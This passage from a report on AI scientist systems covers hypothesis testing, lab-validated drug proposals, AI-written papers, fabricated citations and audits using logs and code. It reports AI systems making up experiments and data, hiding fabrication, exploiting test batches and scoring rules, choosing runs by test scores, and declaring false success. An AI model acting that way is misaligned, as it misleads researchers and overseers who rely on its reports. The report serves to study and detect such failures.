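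| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The first test halved the product, which counted against the hypothesis. The final figure implies that the third test, which failed to produce a p-value, halved it again. The product still passed 10 after the fourth test, and POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

To measure how often POPPER accepts false hypotheses, the researchers created some by shuffling the columns of their datasets, which destroyed any real relationships. The target rate was 10%. POPPER accepted 10.3% of the false hypotheses in a benchmark covering six fields, and 8.2% and 8.5% in two sets of hypotheses about genes. It accepted between 58% and 64% of the true ones. Nine computational biologists did about as well on one of the gene sets but took almost ten times as long.

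The guarantee depends on the AI agents designing relevant tests and calculating valid p-values. When the researchers removed the relevance check, the miss rates on the two gene sets rose to 34% and 30%. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the miss rate on one of the sets was 78%. Misinterpreting a p-value was the most common cause of failure, accounting for 36% of cases, while invented information accounted for under 1%.

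False hypotheses are also harder to catch in real data than in shuffled data. Two genes may be active in the same tissues because a third gene controls both, so a hypothesis that one regulates the other could pass a correlation test and still be false. Shuffling removes these misleading patterns along with the real ones, so the measured miss rates may understate the miss rate for causal claims.

POPPER also limits errors only for each hypothesis separately. If it tested the 200 hypotheses above and accepted 10% of the false ones and 60% of the true ones, it would pass 19 false hypotheses and 6 true ones, so 76% of its hits would be wrong. Raising the threshold from 10 to 1,000 would cut the 19 false hits to about 0.2, but the hypothesis about ZAP70 would no longer pass. Huang and colleagues leave controlling the share of false hits to future work.

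### Google's Co-Scientist in the laboratory

A new experiment can test a hypothesis on evidence that the AI system has never seen. On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, two systems whose hypotheses had been tested in the laboratory. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) described most of the hypotheses as straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease.

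Co-Scientist uses several AI agents to generate hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in pairs. It gives each hypothesis an Elo rating. These ratings rise as the system spends more time on a problem, but the system assigns them itself. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rank its answers to 11 research problems against those of three other AI models. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, though random ranking would give 2.5.

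For the main laboratory test, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Some evidence already supported all three. One of them, binimetinib, had limited effect in a clinical trial on patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease.

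The researchers then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and only KIRA6 had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while a line of non-leukaemia cells needed 180. That result is promising for the first line, because the drug harmed the cancer cells at a much lower dose than the other cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was more toxic to the non-leukaemia cells than to those two lines.

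Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations, and the researchers tested each in two leukaemia cell lines. Five combinations worked better than expected from the effects of the individual drugs in one line, and three in the other, but only two did so in both. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts picked three of the system's suggested targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.

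We can't calculate Co-Scientist's own success rate from these results, because experts chose which proposals to test. They may have screened out many bad ideas, and perhaps some good ones. The successes are also only a first step towards a treatment, since many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

Another test used a question that researchers had already answered but not published. After years of work, José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues had found that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria in particles that take their tails from different viruses, which lets the particles infect more kinds of bacteria. According to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025), Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched this answer. Penadés said in Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research,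 say Imperial researchers* that the team had deliberately set a question it had already explored.

Because the problem was already solved, the researchers could check Co-Scientist's answer immediately. But the system had access to the team's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could use only tails made inside the same cell, and they later learned that tails from outside also work. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer partly because it overlooked the assumed limit that had held the researchers back. The match is still useful evidence that the system can connect published results, but one question isn't enough to show how often it would succeed.

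Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and may miss earlier work behind paywalls. It also has little access to failed experiments, since scientists often don't publish them. It could therefore propose an idea as new when another laboratory has already tried it without success.

### Robin and the claim of a new treatment

Robin combines literature searches with analysis of new experiments. FutureHouse used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and proposed 30 drugs that might do this. FutureHouse's scientists tested the five top-ranked candidates and gave Robin the data. One of them, a research compound called Y-27632, worked. Robin then suggested more drugs. The scientists tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, which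 doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

The first version of *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis, but only 1.75-fold in a human analysis of the same experiment. Both analyses showed that the drug worked, so checking only that conclusion would have missed the difference. The paper put the larger figure in the main text and mentioned the human result in brackets. Later accounts give Robin's figure as 1.89-fold, which is close to the human one.

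Analysts have to decide which cells and signals to count in this kind of experiment, and reasonable people can choose differently, but a fourfold difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pursue the drug. The laboratory test compared the drugs, but Robin's software had to interpret the result, much as A-Lab's software had to identify the materials the lab had made.

Ghareeb and colleagues said that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, but they acknowledged that scientists had already suggested the same class of drugs for the wet form. Robin's search had also found a paper showing that Y-27632, the first successful drug, helps these eye cells clear debris. That drug was therefore already known to have the effect Robin was looking for, and ripasudil acts on the same enzyme.

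Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist, defended the idea in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. He said the wet and dry forms of macular degeneration share some early changes but have different genetic risk factors and diverge as they progress. That is a fair reason to treat the dry form as a separate problem. The pairing of drug and disease may well be new, but the reasoning behind it went only slightly beyond published work.

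In a May 2026 update to FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say they have since validated results in cells taken directly from human eyes. This is stronger evidence than the original experiments on a standard laboratory cell line, but it isn't an independent replication because it comes from Robin's makers.

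The update also describes a second candidate, KL001, an experimental drug that alters the cells' daily rhythm. To the team's knowledge, nobody had suggested this mechanism before. If they are right, KL001 is a better example of an original idea than ripasudil, but it is further from use because nobody has yet given it to people. Nature Asia (2026) notes that treatments based on Robin's suggestions would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

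## Research papers written by AI systems

Robin and Co-Scientist depended on people to run their laboratory experiments. AI scientist systems mostly work on computing problems, where they can write and run the experiments themselves as programs. They then write papers about the results, which adds another source of error because a system can run a sound experiment and still describe it wrongly.

### From idea to manuscript

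*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence for producing a paper. A person gives the system a published paper and its code. A language model lists the paper's limitations and proposes a way to improve its method. A coding agent, meaning a model that can read and edit files, writes a program to test the idea. Once the program runs without crashing, the agent revises it until the new method scores higher than the original, for up to 50 rounds. The system then runs ablation studies, which change or remove one part of the method at a time to measure how much each part matters. Finally, a writing agent drafts the paper from the code and summaries of the results, then revises it three times, partly in response to comments from AI reviewers.

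Suppose the finished paper reports that the new method classifies 82% of images correctly, compared with 80% for the original. A problem at any step could make the 82% misleading. Some of these problems show up only in the workflow log, which records everything the system did, including the runs it discarded.

| Step | How the 82% could mislead | Where the problem would show |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The original method was too weak to be a useful comparison | The paper |
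| Code | The program runs a different method from the one in the paper | The code |
| Runs | The system tried many versions and kept a lucky one | The workflow log |
| Tables and figures | The number comes from another version of the program | The results files |
| Text | No run produced the number | The results files |

Repeated tries make a lucky success likely, just as testing many hypotheses does. If a useless revision has a 5% chance of beating the original, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 independent tries will do so.

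### An outside test of an early system

The first widely known system of this kind was the AI Scientist, released in 2024 by the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, such as software that predicts which films a person will like. They gave it working code, a set of film ratings and two starting ideas, and it added ten of its own.

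Five of the 12 experiments failed visibly because of coding errors and produced no papers. The other seven each led to a manuscript, and four of those manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. With so few manuscripts, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 18% to 90%.

One of the starting ideas was e-fold cross-validation. Researchers often test a model by dividing their data into, say, ten parts and testing on each part in turn. The e-fold method saves energy by using fewer parts when that is enough for a reliable result. The AI Scientist was supposed to try two, three, four and five parts, but its program always used two and didn't rerun the ordinary method for comparison. The e-fold method appeared to perform better than the ordinary one, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the method can only save energy.

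Another manuscript claimed that an algorithm had become more energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116. It didn't discuss whether the one-second difference could be due to chance, or mention that the new version used more memory. Only comparing the manuscript's numbers with the results files would not have caught this mistake.

The system also labeled all 12 ideas as new after a keyword search. Some were well established, and researchers had already published papers on e-fold cross-validation under that name.

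The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer, which recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts. It made some fair criticisms but missed the most serious problems, including the flawed results. Its rejections were not very informative, because it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, four of which a conference had accepted.

Nobody deliberately tried to make the system fail, so these are natural error rates. But they come from one topic, one dataset and one very old model. Current systems probably produce far fewer crashes and obviously incomplete manuscripts.

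### Manuscripts checked against their own code

Miyai and colleagues used a stronger coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to generate six papers from each of three published ones, and compared the manuscripts with the code and results. A researcher who knew the original work well chose the best of each six, and the errors below come from the three chosen papers.

None of the three papers cited a nonexistent work or used test data improperly. But at least two described extra experiments that the system had never run, even though the writing agent was instructed not to do this. The invented experiments were in the supporting analysis, where readers would be less likely to notice them than in the main results. One paper described a step that was switched off in the code. Two reported patterns that weren't evident in their figures.

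Some of the invented results came from the review process. When an AI reviewer complained during development that a draft had too few ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score went up. The researchers told the agent not to invent results, but it often still did unless it also had clear, detailed summaries of the real ones, and some invented results remained even with both measures.

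The coding agent also produced false gains. In one project, the task was to score images to distinguish familiar kinds of object from unfamiliar ones. The standard test code puts familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The agent often wrote programs that adjusted each score using statistics from the whole batch, which can reveal whether its images are familiar.

Suppose scores in both groups range from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.4 for familiar images and 0.5 for unfamiliar ones. If the program adds ten times the batch average to each score, familiar images will score between 4 and 5 and unfamiliar ones between 5 and 6, so the method will appear to separate them perfectly. In ordinary use, the two kinds of image would arrive mixed together and the advantage would disappear. Even if the paper, code and results were all consistent, catching the error would require knowing how the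 test worked.

Miyai and colleagues describe the kinds of error they found but don't count them across all 18 papers, so their study doesn't give an error rate. They noticed that some of the six versions of one paper got higher scores from an AI reviewer than the version they chose, but contained more invented numbers and claims.

### Tasks that nobody could complete honestly

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that they could not complete honestly. In one, a model had to write a maintenance report from a sensor data file that contained column headings but no readings. The right response was to stop and explain the problem. The benchmark has 33 tasks, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct, and seven models attempted each task, for 231 runs in total.

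The researchers judged that 36 runs (15.6%) involved misconduct. They classed about 43 more as flawed, meaning unsound but not dishonest. Together these make up the headline figure of 34.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct in one of its 33 runs, GPT-5.2 in two and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12. The most common kinds were inventing missing data and breaking an explicit constraint, such as a requirement to use a particular tool. Each occurred in 7 of 21 runs. No model tuned its method on the test data or reported only the favourable measures.

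Claude committed misconduct once, on the empty sensor file. It reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3 °C, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that did not appear in the file.

In another task, a shop set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so higher sales led to more advertising, whether or not advertising also raised sales. In a code comment, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible way to handle this problem, but it then used a simpler method that did not account for it and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%.

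The benchmark is useful for showing what models do when they should stop, but its 34.2% figure doesn't estimate how often AI-written papers are wrong, because real research tasks are rarely impossible. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure alongside the results from Beel and colleagues but notes that the studies examine different settings.

The instructions also made stopping difficult. They told the models not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, so a model had to disobey them to give the right response. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this by running the three missing-data tasks with and without those instructions, 63 times each:

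| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with made-up data | 36 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| Hid the fact that the data were made up | 13 of 63 | 2 of 63 |

Removing the pressure hardly changed how often the models made up data, but it made them much more likely to admit it. This matters to a reader, but an admission isn't always enough, because in some runs the model mentioned a problem in its limitations section but left its conclusions and recommendations unchanged.

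The paper's abstract overstates the result. It says that all seven models generated data in the missing-data tasks instead of acknowledging that the tasks were impossible, but this happened only 57% of the time in the repeated runs. The grades also involve some judgment. The researchers labeled the runs themselves, using checklists they had written in advance, and didn't measure how often they agreed with each other. The language models they tried as graders were less than 85% accurate, even with the checklists and the full record of each run.

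### Google's attempt to tie every claim to evidence

Google has built an AI scientist system that records the evidence for its claims as it writes. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Google's announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), uses a slightly different name for the same system.

ScientistOne first writes an outline in which each factual claim has a tag pointing to its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log or a cited paper. Ordinary software checks that the evidence exists and that the main score matches the best run. A language model then looks for problems that the software can't detect, such as contradictions and exaggerated claims. Once the system has written the full paper, a "claim verifier" compares each claim with its source again, because a change of wording can alter the meaning. Another pass rewrites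 or removes the claims that fail.

In 15 papers, the verifier matched 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) to the experiment log. Most of the 12 mismatches were false alarms. However, the verifier accepts numbers that differ from the log by up to 5%, which is enough to reverse some conclusions. If the old method scored 100 and the new one 97, a paper that reported 101 for the new method would pass.

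Google also designed an audit for finished papers from any system, with four checks:

1. Rerun the submitted code and compare its score with the score in the paper.
2. Ask a panel of language models whether the code broke the rules of the task, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program.
3. Look up every reference in scholarly databases.
4. Ask a panel of language models whether the paper describes the method that the code uses.

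Google applied the audit to ScientistOne and four rivals, including the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data through cloud networks. These tasks were not designed to be impossible, so the results are closer to natural error rates than those of SciIntegrity-Bench. The score check leaves out one problem because scores on it depend on the computer's speed.

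| System | Score reproduced | Code broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

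In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures on the score check, the score in the paper came from a different run. One paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation study, but the submitted code scored 22.79. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same pattern in the AI-written papers they examined.

A failed rerun doesn't always mean the original number was false. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because the submission lacked files they needed. These programs may have produced the reported scores in their original setting, but a reader can't confirm this.

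A paper can also report roughly the right score for a method that its code doesn't implement. AutoResearchClaw reported 3,311 on a scheduling task, and the rerun averaged 3,214, about 3% lower. The paper credited the result to a compact data encoding and a quick way to estimate costs, but the code contained neither. The system's writing agent never sees how the program works, so it makes up a description from other information about the experiment.

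### How far to trust Google's comparison

Google tested its own system, ScientistOne, against rival systems, using checks that closely resemble the ones it had built into ScientistOne. For example, ScientistOne takes all its references from Semantic Scholar, one of the databases the audit searches. Its perfect score for references is therefore unsurprising, though still useful to readers.

Google also had to adapt the rival systems to tasks they weren't designed for. AI Scientist-v2 was designed to train neural networks, so Google rewrote many of its instructions. Meng and colleagues attribute most of its rule violations to this mismatch, and advise readers to leave it out when comparing systems on rule-breaking and on whether the method matches the code. The other three rivals described their methods accurately in 20 of 45 papers.

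The audit missed at least one rule violation by ScientistOne. In a task about arranging data in a table, programs from three systems raised their scores with the same trick of putting values in the wrong columns. A majority of the AI judges flagged AI-Researcher's program, but only two of five flagged DeepScientist's and one of five flagged ScientistOne's, so the official count for those two systems is zero. Meng and colleagues disclose this and say the true failure rates are probably higher than reported because they didn't measure how many errors the audit missed.

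ScientistOne's one mismatch between method and code was serious. The system described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but its code was a simple routing method that used no language model. In Google's announcement, Meng and Pfister cite "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of the rival systems' claims, but the research paper attributes the phrase to ScientistOne.

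The research paper contains a similar slip. It says that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five tasks, but its results show that three systems did worse on the cloud-network task. Both mistakes are easy to check against the published evidence, and they show that papers about verification written by people need checking too.

ScientistOne probably makes fewer of these errors than the systems it was compared with, because its design removes some of the causes. But its lead might be smaller in a test that an independent group designed and ran.

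### Invented references in published papers

References deserve separate treatment because some errors in them are very cheap to detect. A reference can fail in three ways:

- The cited work doesn't exist.
- The work exists, but the reference gets its title, author or other details wrong.
- The reference is accurate, but the work doesn't support the claim.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's appeal to a theorem that was missing from a real paper by Larry Guth was an error of the third kind.

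In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of invented references in biomedical papers. They scanned 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to February 2026, with about 125.6 million references, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. They could check only references with an identifier from PubMed, a database of medical research. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that they checked 97.1 million references, of which 4,046 were probably fake.

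According to *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), 2,564 papers contained one or two invented references and 246 contained three or more. In total, 2,810 papers, or about one in 880, contained invented references. About one in 24,000 references was invented.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers had at least one invented reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the affected papers, and never because of the invented references.

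These figures are probably too low. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could include an invented reference only if it carried some other identifier. Many probably had none, so the audit would have excluded them. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers estimated how many of their flags were right but not how many fake references they missed.

The audit also couldn't determine who or what had invented the references. AI is a likely cause of much of the increase, but paper mills, which sell fake research papers, may also have contributed. Topaz told the Chinese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that an AI tool had inserted a fake reference into a commentary he was writing. He missed it when he checked the references himself, but a journal editor caught it.

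### References with the wrong details

Wrong details were much more common than invented papers in a study of physics references. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, asked three AI tools from mid-2025 to find literature for eight research projects. They then checked the 641 suggested references that human experts hadn't also found:

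| Tool | Correct | Wrong details | Nonexistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 46 | 149 | 1 | 196 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 108 | 31 | 0 | 139 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57 | 228 | 21 | 306 |
| All | 211 | 408 | 22 | 641 |

Overall, 33% of the references were correct, 64% had at least one wrong detail and 3% did not exist. The most common mistake was a wrong name for the first author.

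The 3% depends on how the researchers defined a nonexistent reference. They looked up each reference's DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication, and compared the title, first author, year and journal with the official record. If the DOI didn't work, they tried the web link, and if that failed too, they searched for the title. An invented title with a real paper's DOI would therefore count as a real paper with wrong details. In 54 cases, all four details disagreed with the record. If all 54 were inventions, the share of nonexistent references would be 12%.

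Google's audit counted three references in AutoResearchClaw's papers as invented, but the physics study would have counted them as wrong details. All three referred to a real paper from 2013 under the wrong title. The software copied the mistake into three papers from a reading list that people had compiled.

Newer tools may make far fewer of these errors. In July 2026 Hell and colleagues repeated one of the eight projects with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 references they checked were correct. This is not conclusive, since a tool that got 7% of its references wrong would produce 40 correct ones in a row about 5% of the time. Published papers will take a while to reflect any improvement. Topaz told 林 that biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so many of those that appeared in early 2026 were probably written with the tools of mid-2025.

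### Why support is harder to check than existence

Software can usually check whether a cited work exists by searching for its title or DOI in a few databases. This takes seconds, requires no understanding of the subject, and gives a person a short list of suspicious references to examine. The check can fail because databases are incomplete and invented references can closely resemble real ones. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, said that existing tools can't always reliably identify the most realistic fakes.

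To check whether a citation supports a claim, someone has to find the relevant passage in the source and decide whether it justifies the claim. Suppose a paper says that a drug lowers blood pressure in patients and cites a study that found this effect only in rats. The study exists, the citation gives its details correctly, and its title may mention the drug and blood pressure. A checker would have to read enough of the study to notice that the subjects were rats, and the full text may be behind a paywall. Often the mismatch is less obvious, as when the cited result holds only under a condition that the new paper doesn't mention.

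AI scientist systems may choose references without reading the full papers. Jr. AI Scientist retrieved real papers from a database but wrote about the new ones using only summaries of their abstracts, and it sometimes cited them where they weren't relevant. ScientistOne's claim verifier also compares citations with abstracts, so it can't confirm claims that depend on details in the full text. Google's audit doesn't test whether references support the claims they're cited for, so some of ScientistOne's 337 real references could fail to do so.

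Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, distinguish invented references from real ones that don't support the claims they are cited for, and propose checking medical papers in layers. A practical version would have software look up every reference and experts read the sources for the few claims the paper's conclusion depends on.

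## What reviewers catch from the paper, and what they catch from logs and code

Reviewers at journals and conferences work mainly from the finished paper. When an AI scientist system did the research, they could also ask for its code and workflow log. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much this extra material helps. The study looked for four faults in the workflows of two such systems, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory (which can run alone or with human feedback), then tested whether an AI auditor could detect them.

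### A research task with no history

The systems had to develop a program that sorts sequences of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule. Under one rule, a sequence counts as "accept" only if it has exactly three triangles and an even number of squares, its fourth symbol is red, and its first triangle comes before its first circle.

Luo and colleagues invented this task because an existing one would have made the results harder to interpret. The models behind these systems were trained on much of the internet and may have memorized the answers to public tests. They may also choose a public dataset because it is popular, and an observer could wrongly conclude that they chose it because it is easy. With an invented task, the researchers could set the difficulty of each dataset, and they knew the best score to expect from an honest method.

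### Benchmarks, test data and metrics

To see how the systems choose benchmarks (datasets used to test a method), the team gave them 20 datasets with meaningless names, in random order, and asked for four. Agent Laboratory chose without regard to difficulty, taking the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly across the five levels of difficulty, but when the team showed it the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

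The next test was for leakage, which happens when a system uses the test data to build its method. The team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the flipped labels.

Luo and colleagues found no such leakage in 20 runs of each system. However, AI Scientist-v2 scored above 97% in four runs because it had replaced the dataset with a smaller or artificial one, and Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. Agent Laboratory's papers on those two runs didn't disclose the change, and AI Scientist-v2's papers sometimes didn't either. A reader who didn't know about the flipped labels would have taken a score of 100% for an excellent result.

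To test whether the systems would report only the higher of two scores, the team supplied two equally reasonable ways to score a program. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many colours. The team then used mislabeled test sequences to make one score lower than the other.

Which scores Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on their order in the instructions. When the shape score was listed first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the colour score should have been higher. When the colour score was listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it left out the less favourable score, but three runs are too few to show a pattern. AI Scientist-v2 reported neither score in 16 of its 40 runs and used other measures instead. Luo and colleagues concluded that the choices were arbitrary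 and found no sign of deliberate misuse.

### Reporting the run that did best on the test

Both systems had the fourth fault, which was using test results to choose which experiment to report. Researchers are supposed to develop a method on training and validation data and use the test data once, at the end. These systems run several candidate experiments, and a language model with access to the test scores picks the most promising one.

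The team collected 20 projects, each with five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. It then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, so the candidate that had done best in development now had the worst test score. A model that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
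|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in development | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in development | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

The reversal was an extreme case, since the same candidate often leads on both kinds of data. The experiment shows that test scores sway the choice, but not how much they inflate the results in a typical paper.

Reviewers can't tell from a finished paper whether a system tested several methods and reported only the best. Suppose two systems each report that a new method is 74% accurate. One developed a single method and tested it once. The other tested five and dropped the four that scored between 69% and 72%. The two papers and the code submitted with them could be identical. Rerunning that code, as Google's audit of AI-written papers did, would give 74% both times. But the first figure is a fair estimate of the method's accuracy on new data, while the second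 is probably too high. Even an expert reviewer with unlimited time would need a log of the dropped runs to tell the two cases apart.

### The audit

For the audit, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 research projects for each fault, half of which had it. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model. It checked for one fault at a time, following written instructions for recognising it, first with only the paper and then with the logs and code as well.

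| Fault | Paper alone: miss rate | Paper alone: false alarm rate | With logs and code: miss rate | With logs and code: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmarks | 33% | 52% | 13% | 42% |
| Leakage of test data | 53% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 58% | 44% | 24% | 29% |
| Best-run selection | 68% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| All four | 53% | 44% | 22% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor gave the right answer 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. With logs and code, it was right 74.0% of the time, but it still missed a third of the cases of best-run selection, even with the record of the dropped runs.

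*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), the revised version published in *PNAS*, gives higher figures of 53.7% and 81.5%. It adds a fifth fault, undisclosed data replacement, which the leakage test had revealed. This can't explain the whole rise to 81.5%, because if accuracy on the original four faults had stayed at 74.0%, the auditor would have needed 111.5% on the fifth. The auditor or the test cases must have changed too, but the article doesn't explain how. The summary scores imply that the auditor with logs and code still missed about a fifth of the faults, while its false alarm rate fell from 30% to roughly 16%.

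Part of the contrast between the two conditions comes from how the team built the test. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. For leakage, they edited the code to mix test data into the training data and changed the logs to match. They don't mention editing the papers, and if the papers stayed the same, an auditor who saw only the paper had no way to detect the leakage. The other two faults arose naturally, so they are better evidence of what an auditor can catch from the paper alone. Accuracy on them was still close to chance, at 57.5% for choice of benchmarks and 53.5% for best-run selection.

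The auditor also knew which fault to look for. Luo and colleagues warn that it isn't a general-purpose auditor and may fail on faults nobody has described to it. A stronger model would probably get more out of the logs, but it couldn't recover information the paper leaves out. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for AI-generated research.

### AI-written papers in ordinary peer review

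Reviewers have already approved an AI-written paper without seeing its logs or code. In 2025 the makers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with the organisers' consent. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers knew some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The makers withdrew it, as they had planned from the start, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise.

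The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. On average, about two of three typical submissions would get in, and at least one would 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), so one acceptance out of three is not a strong result. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage and checked that the code carried out the proposed idea. Lu and colleagues judged one of the papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. They say the system's common faults are naive ideas, wrong implementations, weak methods, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations.

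Other acceptances involved more human help or a less conventional venue. A paper by a system called Zochi got into the main 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which is much more selective than a workshop. A paper by another system, Carl, was accepted at the 2025 ICLR workshops. According to Luo and colleagues, people had to verify both systems' work at three checkpoints. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes AI agents' attempts to pursue four research ideas. Three failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, where AI systems were both authors and reviewers. The agents often declared success despite obvious failures.

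We can't infer from these acceptances how often reviewers miss faults, because they also judge whether work is interesting and can accept a paper for that reason without checking it for faults.

Lu and colleagues also compared the decisions of the AI Scientist's automated reviewer with ICLR's own decisions on papers submitted to the conference. On papers from 2025, the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers had the same score in a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two groups judged the same papers. But the automated reviewer was more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the second human group accepted only 17% of those that the first had rejected. Rejected papers aren't necessarily wrong, but a reviewer that accepts half of them is a poor filter.

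### Fabricated papers that AI reviewers accepted

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on papers with no research behind them. GPT-5 invented the data, drew the figures and wrote the text, using tricks such as claiming enormous gains, comparing the method only with baselines that made it look good, or hiding a gap in a proof. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored each paper, and a paper passed if its average score reached a threshold.

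The team used two thresholds. The first, 7, was the score at which the AI reviewers' acceptance rate for real ICLR submissions came closest to the conference's, about 32%. Papers with exaggerated gains passed this threshold 67% of the time, twice as often as real ones. The second, 6.67, was the score above which human reviewers would accept at least half of the papers, and 82% of the papers with exaggerated gains passed it. The two thresholds differ by one point from one reviewer. The 82% was the highest of twelve results, and the lowest was 32%, for papers with selective comparisons at the stricter threshold.

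The reviewers sometimes raised concerns about a paper's integrity but approved it anyway. Depending on the trick, at least one reviewer raised such a concern in 31% to 52% of papers. When o3 raised one, it still gave the paper a passing score 26% to 52% of the time.

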